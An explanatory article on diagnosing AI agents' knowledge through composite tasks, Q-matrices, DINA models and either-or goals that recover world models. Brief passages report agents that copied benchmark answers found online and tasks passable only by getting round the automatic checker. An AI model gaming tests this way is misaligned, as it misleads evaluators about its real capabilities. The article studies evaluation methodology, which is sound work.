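# Using composite multi-step tasks to find which parts of an agent's knowledge are sound

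## What a composite task can show about an agent's knowledge

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as filling in web forms, editing code or steering a robot, to reach a goal. Developers mostly measure agents by setting them a list of tasks and reporting the share they complete. That share shows how often an agent succeeds, but not what it has right or wrong about its environment. This matters when someone wants to use the agent for a task outside the list.

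A composite task joins several smaller tasks, so success depends on particular pieces of knowledge. To book a flight, for example, an agent has to read a timetable, compare fares and fill in a form, and a mistake in any of these steps can spoil the booking. Researchers in reinforcement learning, language-model evaluation and AI safety choose which pieces of knowledge a task will need, then use the agent's passes and failures to infer which pieces it has.

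### A robot, a key and a door

A common test world simulates a robot in a house with two rooms and a locked door between them. The key lies on the floor of the room where the robot starts, and the robot has to reach a green square in the other room. In Farama's *Door Key*, a version of this world from the MiniGrid collection of small grid worlds, the agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick up an object, or "toggle" whatever is in front of it, which is how it opens the door. It earns a reward only if it reaches the green square before time runs out, and the reward is larger if it gets there sooner.

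The house is the *environment*. A *state* is a full description of the house at one moment: where the robot stands, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open, closed or locked. An *action* is anything the robot can do in a state. A *transition* consists of a state, an action taken in it, the state that follows, and the probability of that outcome. Suppose the lock is stiff and turns nine times in ten. In one transition, the robot is at the door with the key in hand, it takes the action "toggle", and the door opens, with probability 0.9. Without the key, the same action opens the door with probability 0. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. When that probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there, the environment is a controlled Markov process. *General agents contain world models*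 (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines most of the terms below for this kind of environment.

A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, given its goal and what has happened. A *world model* is an estimate of the transition probabilities. A robot that behaves as if the lock turned 85 times in 100 has an estimate off by 0.05. A *part* is one unit of knowledge under test. It can be a fact (the key is in the first room), a skill (picking the key up), or a prediction of what an action does in a given state (the key turns the lock). A part is *sound* if it matches the truth within a stated allowed error, so the estimate of 0.85 is sound if the allowed error is 0.1 but not if it is 0.01.

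Some parts of an agent's knowledge matter far more than others. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that in the door-and-key world, picking up works only in the very few states where the agent faces the key, and opening works only in the single state where it holds the key and faces the door. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, call such decision-critical transitions bottlenecks, and give logging in and submitting a checkout form as examples from the web. An agent can be completely wrong about the rest of the house and still reach the square, as long as its route doesn't depend on those errors.

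### Sequence, alternatives and nesting

The simplest composite task is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must meet in order, such as taking the key, opening the door, and reaching the green square. A task's *depth* is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in order, which is three in this example.

A task can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. In the house, the robot might open the door with the key, or ring a bell and wait for the owner. Either is enough, and the task is as deep as its deepest alternative. The robot's choice is evidence of what it knows, as is whether it succeeds. If the lock turns nine times in ten and the owner is at home one day in three, a robot that rings the bell has acted as if it had one of those probabilities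 badly wrong. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent enough at multi-step goals, choices of this kind determine a world model.

Nesting puts one task inside another. In Farama's *Key Corridor*, the key is hidden in another room and the agent has to explore to find it, so fetching the key is a task in itself. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) includes a test world where the key is inside one of six boxes. Written out in full, a nested task is a longer sequence. In the box example, the agent has to open the box, take the key, open the door and reach the square, which gives a depth of four. The instruction can leave out the inner steps, in which case the agent has to work out for itself that they are necessary.

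With a stiff lock even a perfect robot fails now and then, so Richens and colleagues compare an agent with the best possible one instead of with 100%. The *failure rate*, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible chance:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance, for every task in the set.

If the robot gets one try at the lock, its highest possible probability of success is 0.9. A robot that succeeds with probability 0.72 falls short of that by a fifth, so its δ is at least 0.2.

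### What counts as knowledge

"Knowledge" here means what an agent's behaviour shows it can rely on, which is a weaker claim than one about inner beliefs. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with that model, and that it supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They also note that behaviour can understate what an agent knows, since an agent with a good model may plan poorly and fail tasks for which the model was sufficient.

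Cognitive scientists make a related distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, its expression on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. It adds that researchers who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely to passes, questioning whether they reflect competence, while taking failures at face value. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a misleading failure, in which a model that cannot answer a test in the required format may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

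*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a definition from philosophy, that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it tried. Because of the word "reliably", a single lucky run isn't enough. The condition "if it tried" matters for a robot whose job is to sweep the first room. It never tries the door, so we can't infer from its behaviour what it knows about keys.

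### Two agents with the same score

Suppose the robot has ten tasks in the house. Each takes ten moves, with no time to undo a mistake, and the lock is oiled so that the key always turns it. Four tasks require going through the locked door. In the other six, the robot either carries the key to a corner or walks through a door that is already open.

One robot, Gap, executes every move correctly but has one part of its knowledge wrong. It acts as if a locked door would open without a key, so it passes the six tasks that don't involve a locked door and fails the four that do. Another robot, Slip, has no errors in its knowledge but botches one move in twenty on average. Its chance of making ten correct moves in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, on every task, so both robots score about 60%.

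| | Gap | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 60% | about 60% |
| The four locked-door tasks | 0% | about 60% |
| The other six | 100% | about 60% |
| A new task of twenty moves, no locked door | 100% | about 36% |
| A new task of ten moves, with a locked door | 0% | about 60% |

The evidence is in which tasks an agent fails. If Slip fails exactly four tasks in one pass through the list, the chance that they are the four locked-door tasks is 1 in 210. An examiner can use this pattern only if they know beforehand which tasks need the locked door. The key-carrying tasks are also useful because Gap passes them, which shows that its problem is not in picking up the key.

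Repeated runs also help distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random just as often. Accuracy alone cannot do this, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They measure consistency as the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that passed. Gap scores 1 because it passes either all or none of its runs on each task. If Slip passes three runs in five on every task, it scores 0.04.

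Real agents show both Slip and Gap. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task and found low consistency in all of them, including recent ones, so Slip is common. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) planted everyday hazards in office-and-phone tasks, such as an email in which a friend contradicts the user's instruction, and gave 13 models four attempts at each task. For 12 of them, the best of four attempts with the hazards still scored below a single attempt without them. Retrying would have fixed most scattered slips, so these results indicate Gap as well.

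Language models with similar total scores on ordinary tests often differ in which parts they do well on. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of open-weight models with similar overall accuracy on a large pool of English questions. The median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 percentage points, while the average difference within individual subjects had a median of 4.70. Some of this may be noise, since each subject has fewer questions than the whole pool. More specifically, *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on arithmetic with dates and times. Qwen2.5-3B scored 31.84% and Granite-3.3-8B scored 32.46%. On 65 problems about overlapping free time and meeting slots, Qwen could not solve 15 even when given every intermediate answer, compared with 5 for Granite.

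### What a failure can mean

If time runs out and the door is still shut, the robot may be *missing a part* of the knowledge it needs, as Gap is. In that case, it should fail every other task that depends on the same part. This prediction makes the explanation the most useful one to establish, and an examiner can check it.

The robot may also be able to do each part of the task but fail to combine them. It picks up the key on request, and it opens the door when someone hands it the key, but it cannot do one and then the other. Failing the whole task after passing every part alone is a *composition failure*. A *component test*, which tests one part on its own, cannot detect this failure. An and colleagues found that component tests overestimated what their models could do in longer problems.

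An *execution slip* is a mistake an agent makes even though it has the knowledge a task requires and can combine it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated slips by removing other sources of error. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total, so the models didn't need to plan or supply any knowledge of their own. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

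This follows the same arithmetic as Slip. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, then t steps succeed with probability pᵗ, which falls to one half at t = ln 0.5 / ln p, or about 69 steps when p = 0.99. The models did worse than a constant p would imply, since their accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because their own earlier errors accumulated in the preceding text. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So a model can fail a long task in one setting and complete it in another, even though both require the same knowledge.

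The last possibility is a *faulty test*, where the key does not fit the lock and no robot could have opened it. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had honestly passed. In 14 of them, the task author's own solution failed. Crashes and other infrastructure faults dominated 8 more, 4 could be passed only by getting round the automatic checker, and 21 lacked enough evidence that a solution existed. The remaining 78 were candidates for real difficulty. On one of the discarded tasks, all 18 attempts had crashed before any substantive work began, but it was still recorded as 0%, like the others. Even for the 78, the audit does not establish that the agents failed at the step the task author had in mind, because an agent can spend its time installing software and never get to the problem.

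### What a pass can mean

A pass may mean that the agent has the knowledge, or that it found a way to succeed without it. For example, a robot might reach the green square only because someone left a gap in the wall. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a capability only if success required that capability. Agents often pass without the capability being tested. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that found the test's own data online and copied the answers. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call such results unearned passes, a term that also covers wrong or incomplete work that the checker accepted.

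An agent can complete a task without the knowledge it was meant to test, even without cheating, and the gap may not show until the task changes. In a maze game called Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest takes a key. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that was trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys and did well. When it was moved to mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. During training, collecting keys and pursuing chests had led to nearly the same behavior.

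That agent had the wrong goal rather than faulty knowledge, but the examiner faces the same difficulty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a similar maze, calls a level "distinguishing" if the two goals lead to clearly different behaviour. Most levels with ten keys and three chests are roughly distinguishing, and most with three keys and ten chests are not. For composite tasks in general, the question is which designs would make a missing part, a failure to combine parts, an execution slip, a faulty test and a workaround each produce a different pattern of results.

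## Listing the parts and matching tasks to them

An examiner who wants to trace failures to a missing part has to decide beforehand what the parts are and which tasks need them. Educational testers record this in a *Q-matrix*, a table with a row for each task, a column for each part, and a 1 wherever the task needs the part. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (Gu and Xu, 2017) credits the psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka with proposing it in 1983. The Q-matrix became the basis of *cognitive diagnosis*, a family of statistical methods for estimating which skills a student has, rather than giving a single mark as an ordinary exam does.

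In the house with the locked door, the examiner might list three parts: picking up the key, opening the door while holding the key, and finding the way to the green square. The following table matches these parts to three tasks of increasing depth.

| Task | Picking up the key | Opening the door | Finding the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the key and open the door | 1 | 1 | 0 |
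| Take the key, open the door and reach the square | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether each 1 is correct depends on the house as well as the task. If the wall has a gap, the robot can reach the square without the key or the door, so the last row is wrong.

### From results to parts

DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate", is a basic model for reading results against such a table. In DINA an agent either has a part or lacks it, and its *profile* is the list of parts it has. Three parts allow 2³ = 8 profiles. A task needs all of its parts at once, and extra parts cannot make up for a missing one. For task j, with slip probability sⱼ and guessing probability gⱼ,

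P(pass) = 1 − sⱼ if the agent has every part that task j needs,

P(pass) = gⱼ if it lacks at least one of them.

DINA also assumes that, for a given profile, results on different tasks are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

In DINA, a "guess" can be luck or a workaround. A "slip" can be an isolated mistake or a composition failure, because DINA has no separate term for an agent that has every part but can't combine them. If an agent passes every component test but keeps failing the deep task, the estimated slip rate for that task will be high.

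Suppose the examiner thinks the robot has each of the three parts with probability 0.5, independently, and that every task has a slip probability of 0.1 and a guessing probability of 0.2. The chance that the robot has all three parts is 0.5³, or 12.5%. On the deepest task, its chance of passing is

0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.2875.

If the agent passes, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.1125 / 0.2875, or about 39%, that all three parts are present. That is about three times the starting figure, but at least one part is still more likely than not to be missing. The probability that any given part is present rises from 50% to 65%.

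A failure changes much less. The probability that the robot has, say, the door part becomes

(0.125 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.8) / 0.7125,

or about 44%, down from 50%. The failure could be due to any of the three parts, so it counts only slightly against each. Failing a task that needs only the door part would lower it from 50% to 11%.

The composite failure is more useful when other results narrow the possible causes. If the robot also passes one component test each for the key and the door, the probability that it can find the square falls from 44% to 29%, even though no task has tested that skill alone.

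### Why nested tasks are not enough

Each of the three tasks in the table adds one step to the one before, so even without slips or guesses they produce only four patterns of results for the eight possible profiles.

| Parts the robot has | Take the key | Also open the door | Also reach the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | pass | pass | pass |
| Key and door | pass | pass | fail |
| Key only, or key and square | pass | fail | fail |
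| Any profile without the key | fail | fail | fail |

A robot that cannot pick up the key fails all three tasks, so the examiner learns nothing about the other two parts. Repeating the tasks doesn't help. The examiner has to test the later parts without the earlier ones, by starting the robot at the door with the key already in its hand, and by starting it in the second room. With these two component tests added, each of the eight profiles gives a different pattern of results.

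Usually the examiner also has to estimate the slip and guessing probabilities, and does so from the results of many test takers. A model is *identifiable* if no two different sets of values would produce the same distribution of results. Here the values are the slip and guessing probabilities and the share of test takers with each profile. Gu and Xu proved that DINA is identifiable exactly when the table meets three conditions:

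- For every part, some task needs that part and nothing else. A table with this property is *complete*.
- At least three tasks need each part.
- After the examiner sets aside one single-part task for each part, no two parts have the same column in the rest of the table.

The five tasks give a complete table, but only two of them require knowing the way to the square. The key and door columns are also identical in the two rows that remain when the single-part tasks are removed. A sixth task, in which the door is already open and the robot has to carry the key to the square, fixes both problems because it needs the key and square parts but not the door part.

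*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) covers the harder case in which the examiner has to recover the table itself from the results. It finds that K parts require at least K + ⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 tasks, which is six tasks for three parts and 34 for 28 parts.

Testing more agents doesn't fix a bad table of tasks and parts. In one simulation by Gu and Xu, 100,000 test takers attempted ten tasks on two parts, and eight of the tasks needed both parts. Two sets of estimates fitted the results equally well, though one put the guessing probabilities on the two single-part tasks at 0.20 and 0.20 and the other put them at 0.32 and 0.05. Partial credit doesn't remove the problem either, since *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) derives the same conditions for tasks with graded marks.

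These theorems are about populations of test takers and assume that every possible profile occurs in the population. An examiner with a single agent has to take the slip and guessing probabilities from other agents or estimate them from repeated runs. If those probabilities are known, a complete table is enough to tell the profiles apart.

### Parts that presuppose other parts

Nested tasks would be enough if some profiles could not occur. Knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne introduced in 1985, deals with this case. For example, a student can master quadratic equations only after linear equations (Cui, Do and Sachan, 2026, *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*). A *knowledge state* is the set of concepts a learner has mastered, and it is valid only if it includes the prerequisites of every concept in it. The valid states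 together form the *knowledge space*.

If the robot's three parts formed a chain, with the key a prerequisite for the door and the door for the square, only four of the eight profiles would be possible: none, key only, key and door, and all three. Nested tasks can tell these four apart. But the parts don't form a chain in the house, because a robot that drops every key may still be able to turn one that someone puts in its hand. An examiner who relies on nested tasks is therefore assuming that the parts form a chain, and for a language model that assumption needs its own evidence.

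### Tables for language models

Cognitive diagnosis has long been more common in theory than in practice. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) attributes this to the work of building the Q-matrix by hand, through expert judgement or by analysing what test takers say as they work. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 built Q-matrices for language models in different ways. All four used questions with checkable answers, and none tested agents acting in an environment.

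In *From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an associate professor of finance and two students wrote three questions for each of 70 concepts from China's accountancy exam, then labelled one another's questions. Their agreement was 0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose mathematical abilities and match questions to them. Experts revised the whole list of abilities and spot-checked a tenth of the labels.

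In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) grouped problems by the similarity of their wording and solutions, which assigned each problem to a single part. They then added or moved entries based on the models' results. In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to name the skills each question needs, then automatically merged similar phrases among the 13,276 different ones it produced.

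| Study | Models tested | Questions | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 on accounting | 70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | three mathematics benchmarks | 35 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 hard mathematics problems | 28 |
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 from five benchmarks | 100 |

Liu et al. used DINA. Zhang et al. and Arda et al. used a less strict related model, in which mastery of each part ranges from 0 to 1. A small neural network combines these values into a chance of passing, constrained so that more mastery never lowers that chance.

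### How finely to divide knowledge

A part can be as broad as "uses its memory well" or as narrow as a single transition. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose five broad parts for agents: sensitivity to context, continuity over time, coordination of tools, adaptation to feedback, and monitoring of the agent's progress. The first four correspond to components a developer can change, such as the memory store or the planner. They did not test the proposal with an experiment. Even if it works, a developer who sees a low continuity score will know which component to examine but not which fact the agent lost.

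Broad parts also fit a yes-or-no profile badly. If "opening doors" covers both locked and unlocked doors, a robot that can open only unlocked ones neither has the part nor lacks it. DINA would then treat some of its results as slips or guesses, even though the type of door predicts them.

Narrow parts avoid this, but each needs its own tasks. Kuang and colleagues use three questions per concept. With a guessing probability of 0.2, a model that lacks a concept would answer at least two of the three correctly about one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues found that their estimates were weak or unstable for abilities with fewer than ten questions. Only 19 of their 35 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks. For 14 of those 19, model rankings agreed at least moderately between every pair of benchmarks (a correlation above 0.5).

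Simulations by Liu and colleagues show how much noise matters when there are many parts. With 30 parts, 1,000 tasks, and slip and guessing probabilities of 0.3, their method got about 98% of individual profile entries right but only about 60% of whole profiles. Increasing the number of simulated models from 500 to 3,000 barely helped. Doubling the number of tasks raised the share of correct profiles to about 94%. Keeping 1,000 tasks but using better ones, with both probabilities at 0.2, raised it to about 98%.

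Predictive accuracy doesn't settle how many parts to list. Arda and colleagues tried seven list sizes between 50 and 500 skills, and the AUC for predicting answers to new questions stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. They chose 100 skills mainly because people can read a list of that length. An and colleagues, who had a model break problems into steps, chose 20 or 40 skills per benchmark by trying alternatives.

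Some parts can't be tested alone, however detailed the list is. Zhang and colleagues list "multi-step problem solving" alongside algebra and geometry, but a mathematics problem that requires several steps always requires some mathematics too. Under DINA, a list like this could never give a complete table.

### When the table is wrong

If the table is missing a 1, a failure counts against the wrong parts. Suppose a task needs the key, the door and the square, but the table lists only the key and the door. With the same probabilities as before, a failure lowers the probabilities for the key and door parts from 50% to 36% each and leaves the square at 50%, even if the square alone caused the failure. If the table has a surplus 1, a part gets credit for a success it didn't contribute to, as when the robot walks through the gap in the wall and gets credit for opening the door.

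Tables drawn up by language models contain many errors. Arda and colleagues had three engineers check 780 pairings of a skill with a question, and in 83.6% of cases the majority agreed that the question needed the skill. This check can find skills that were listed wrongly but not skills that were left out. Merging the phrases also made some parts less precise. The skill "Quadratic Formula" covers 451 questions, including one that asks for the greatest value of (a + b)/a for a and b within given ranges, which doesn't require the formula.

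The labels also depend on what the labelling model is given. When Arda and colleagues ran the labelling twice on the questions alone, the overlap between the two sets of labels was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was also given the worked solution, the overlap with the question-only labels fell to 0.37. A second language model compared the two kinds of label and rated neither better overall. This is a problem for an examiner, who would trace the same failure to different parts depending on which labels they used.

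Test results can correct some of these errors. One problem in Liu and colleagues' study asks for the smallest distance from the origin to a curve. Grouping problems by their text put it under the range of functions, and regrouping them using the models' results added solving equations, which the solution requires. The regrouping also moved another problem from complex numbers to solving equations and the range of functions. Liu and colleagues argue that the original label reflected only how the problem looked, but the printed solution includes a case with non-real roots. A part that helps predict which models pass isn't always one that the task logically needs.

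The rule that a task needs all its parts can be wrong too. Arda and colleagues describe a puzzle about trading books that behaves as DINA assumes: models with both of its skills solved it 74% of the time, models with only one solved it 33% or 22% of the time, depending on which, and models with neither solved it 10% of the time. But on an instruction-following question labelled as needing skill with word-count limits and Urdu dialogue, models with only the word-count skill succeeded 97% of the time, slightly more often than models with both. An examiner who assumed the question needed both skills would misinterpret most of the passes.

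### What the profiles add to ordinary scores

Profiles can distinguish models with similar total scores. Kuang and colleagues report that Doubao and Gemini had similar totals on an older finance test, but Doubao was stronger on Chinese regulations and Gemini on leases and debt restructuring. The table matching questions to skills also shows what a test covers before any model takes it. In the data of Arda and colleagues, three of the benchmarks together cover 98 of the 100 skills. A fourth, BIG-Bench Hard, has 5,761 questions but adds only one skill.

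The profiles also predict answers to new questions. Zhang and colleagues report an AUC between 0.80 and 0.89 on unseen questions from the same benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.86 across benchmarks. Arda and colleagues got 0.72 on unseen questions, about three points below a rival method with unnamed dimensions, but their method was more stable. When they retrained from scratch, its estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96 between runs. The rival's estimates correlated at roughly zero, and at most 0.43 after the best possible realignment.

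Stable estimates with clear names could still just repeat scores that were already available. Arda and colleagues tested whether a model's estimated skill helped predict its accuracy on new questions for that skill once other scores were accounted for. After they accounted for the model's five benchmark scores, the average correlation was 0.135, compared with about zero when they shuffled the skill labels. After they accounted for its scores on the 38 subtasks that the benchmarks already report, it was 0.021. So for these benchmarks, a list of subtask scores gives nearly all the information the diagnosis does. The benchmarks were not designed around the table, and questions within a subtask tend to need the same skills, so a finer analysis can add little.

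High slip rates limit what an examiner can infer about a single answer from a diagnosis. In the DINA analysis by Liu and colleagues, models judged to have every part a problem needed still failed it about half the time. The problems were hard, and the average model solved only 26% of them, but such a high slip rate may also mean that the 28 parts leave out something the problems require, or that the models had the parts and failed to combine them. The examiner cannot distinguish between these explanations using such results alone.

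### Whether machine abilities divide as human ones do

Lists of parts usually come from school curricula or psychology, so they describe how people's abilities divide. Cui and colleagues tested whether the prerequisites that hold for people also hold for language models. They took 4,118 mathematics questions with records from 18,066 students, matched them to New York State's learning standards, and gave them to eight models. Students answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and for 72.7% of those correct answers they had also answered every prerequisite question correctly. The best model, Qwen3-80B, answered 92.5% correctly, but it had also answered every prerequisite question correctly for only 48.16% of those answers.

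That comparison may make the students look better than they are, because each attempted only some of the questions, and a short list of prerequisites is easier to satisfy. A manual check of 400 questions also found only 79.3% of the labels correct, though the gap was about as large on the questions that passed the check.

The average share of prerequisites answered correctly is a fairer measure, because it doesn't require a perfect record. For students it was 93.6%, well above their overall accuracy. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 86.2%, against an overall accuracy of 85.0%, so an examiner can infer almost nothing about whether this model got the prerequisites right from its correct answer to a question. The gap was somewhat larger for weaker models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, got 63.8% of the prerequisites right, against an overall accuracy of 55.9%. On this evidence, an examiner should not assume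 that a strong model has sound basic parts because it passes an advanced task.

Models do have regularities of their own. Arda and colleagues found that 52 of the 55 models that had mastered dice-roll combinatorics had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, while only 52 of the 167 that had mastered the divisibility rules had also mastered dice rolls. Divisibility therefore looks like a prerequisite for dice rolls, but any rarer skill can appear to depend on a more common one. Individual links were also fragile, with only 29 appearing at all three mastery cut-offs tried and few of them shared across model families.

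The task groups that psychologists use have not clearly matched models' abilities either. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks in five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. If the groups described real abilities of the models, a model's results on one task should help predict its results on others in the same group. Adding this information lowered the prediction error by 3.02%, with a 95% interval from −5.85% to 6.01%. Of all 600,600 ways to split the tasks into groups of the same sizes, 14.62% did at least as well.

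The test was probably sensitive enough to find a grouping as strong as the human one. When Hou and colleagues simulated models with groups of about that strength, the intended grouping ranked in the top 5% in 97 of 100 simulations. Their direct comparison with people was less decisive. Results within a group correlated more strongly than results across groups among 345 people who did five of the tasks, but not among the models. However, the uncertainty range for the difference between people and models includes zero. The text versions also change what some tasks measure. In the word-list memory task, for example, the list stays visible throughout.

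The models' results do share a strong link to size. In the data of Hou and colleagues, one dimension accounts for 39% of the variation across the 13 tasks and correlates at 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found a similar problem with factor analysis, the method psychologists use to extract abilities from test scores. Applied to language-model benchmarks, it often produces an "ability" that mostly stands in for model size. In Kearns's alternative, size helps determine a model's abilities, and those abilities explain its benchmark scores, allowing for measurement error. This approach fitted the benchmark results better than factor analysis.

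When abilities are correlated, an examiner can use fewer questions. Arda and colleagues profiled 200 new models by starting from the pattern common to earlier ones, so each answer also updated the estimates for related skills. Twenty well-chosen questions predicted benchmark scores as accurately as 100 random ones. But the estimate for a skill that those 20 questions did not test is based on how other models behave, so an examiner looking for an unusual gap in one agent has to test for it directly.

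## Recovering an agent's beliefs from either-or goals

A profile of parts records only whether an agent has each part, but predictions are often inaccurate to some degree. A robot may act as if the stiff lock turned seven times in ten when it turns nine times in ten. To judge whether that prediction is sound, an examiner needs the number the robot acts on. Richens and colleagues found a way to infer it from the robot's choices. The examiner offers two multi-step goals, either of which counts as success, and changes the terms until the robot switches from one to the other.

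Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy, and inverse reinforcement learning uses a world model and a policy to recover the goal. The method of Richens and colleagues solves the third problem in this set, using the policy and the goal to recover the world model.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must always see the full state, and every state must be reachable from every other. The house in the earlier examples doesn't meet the last condition, because nothing locks the door again once the robot has opened it. From here on, suppose the door locks itself whenever it closes, so the robot can try the stiff lock any number of times.

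Each sub-goal consists of a set of states or actions and a time limit, which is "now", "next" or "eventually". "Eventually" sets no deadline, but "next" means the sub-goal must be met on the following step. If the door has to be open right after the robot turns the key, and the lock sticks, the robot has failed that sequence and cannot retry. Without this rule, the robot could keep trying until the lock turned, and its chance of success would be the same for any lock that ever turns.

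The theorem assumes that one failure rate δ covers every goal up to some depth n, and that the agent is deterministic, so the same history and goal always lead to the same action. It assumes nothing about the agent's training or architecture and does not require rational preferences.

### Finding the switch

To find out what the robot acts on, the examiner sets a goal in which it has to try the lock N times, going back to the closed door after each try. The robot can succeed in either of two ways:

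- turn left first, and then have the lock open at most r times in the N tries;
- turn right first, and then have the lock open more than r times.

The first move has no effect on the lock and only shows which option the robot has committed to. After that, the robot can't influence the count, because every try succeeds with the same probability p. Its best chance with "at most r" is therefore the binomial probability

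P(X ≤ r) = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r,

where X is the number of times the lock opens and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of N. Its best chance with "more than r" is one minus this.

"More than r" is the better option when r is low, but "at most r" becomes better as r rises. The examiner raises r from 0 and notes the first value at which the robot turns left. If the robot always takes the likelier option, that value is the median number of successes under the probability it acts on. The table shows the chances for two robots when N = 9, one acting on a probability of 0.35 and the other on 0.73.

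| r | Chance of "at most r" at 0.35 | Choice | Chance of "at most r" at 0.73 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | more than 2 | 0.2% | more than 2 |
| 3 | 61% | at most 3 | 1% | more than 3 |
| 6 | 99% | at most 6 | 46% | more than 6 |
| 7 | 99.9% | at most 7 | 75% | at most 7 |

The robot acting on 0.35 switches at r = 3, and the one acting on 0.73 switches at r = 7. A switch at 3 implies a probability between about 0.29 and 0.39, and a switch at 7 implies one between about 0.71 and 0.82. A robot acting on the true value of 0.9 would switch at 8. If the allowed error is 0.1, a switch at 3 shows that the prediction is unsound, but a switch at 7 doesn't settle whether it is sound, because 0.82 is within 0.1 of the true value and 0.71 is not. The examiner would have to repeat the test with more tries to find out.

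The examiner only needs to see the robot's first move, so later mistakes don't affect the result. Richens and colleagues point out that the examiner can use a binary search instead of trying every value of r, which takes seven questions for N = 100. The goals are deep, however, because each try adds two sub-goals, turning the key at the door and getting a particular outcome. Counting the first move, N tries make a goal of depth 2N + 1, which is 19 for nine tries.

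### How competence limits the error

An imperfect agent doesn't always choose the option that is more likely to succeed. With a failure rate of δ, it can choose the worse option if that option's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the better one's.

Suppose the lock turns 73 times in 100. At r = 6, "at most 6" has a 46% chance and "more than 6" has 54%, so the worse option is about 84% as good. A robot with δ = 0.2 could therefore choose the worse option and switch at 6 instead of 7. It could not switch at 5, where the worse option is only about a quarter as good. It also could not wait until 8, because it would then be choosing a 25% chance over a 75% one at r = 7. The better the agent is at these goals, the closer its switch must be to the correct value of r.

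Theorem 1 makes this precise. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's switch, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Since n − 1 = 2N, the right-hand side equals √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ). The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean, to show that the switch is at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the expected number of successes.

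For the lock that turns nine times in ten and a robot with δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.11 at depth 19 and 0.034 at depth 201. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 1,125 tries, or a depth of 2,251. The bound is also informative for poor agents. With δ = 0.9, the robot may have only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, yet the error at depth 201 is still at most 0.095. For very small δ and deep goals, Richens and colleagues derive a faster rate, with an error of order δ/√n + 1/n.

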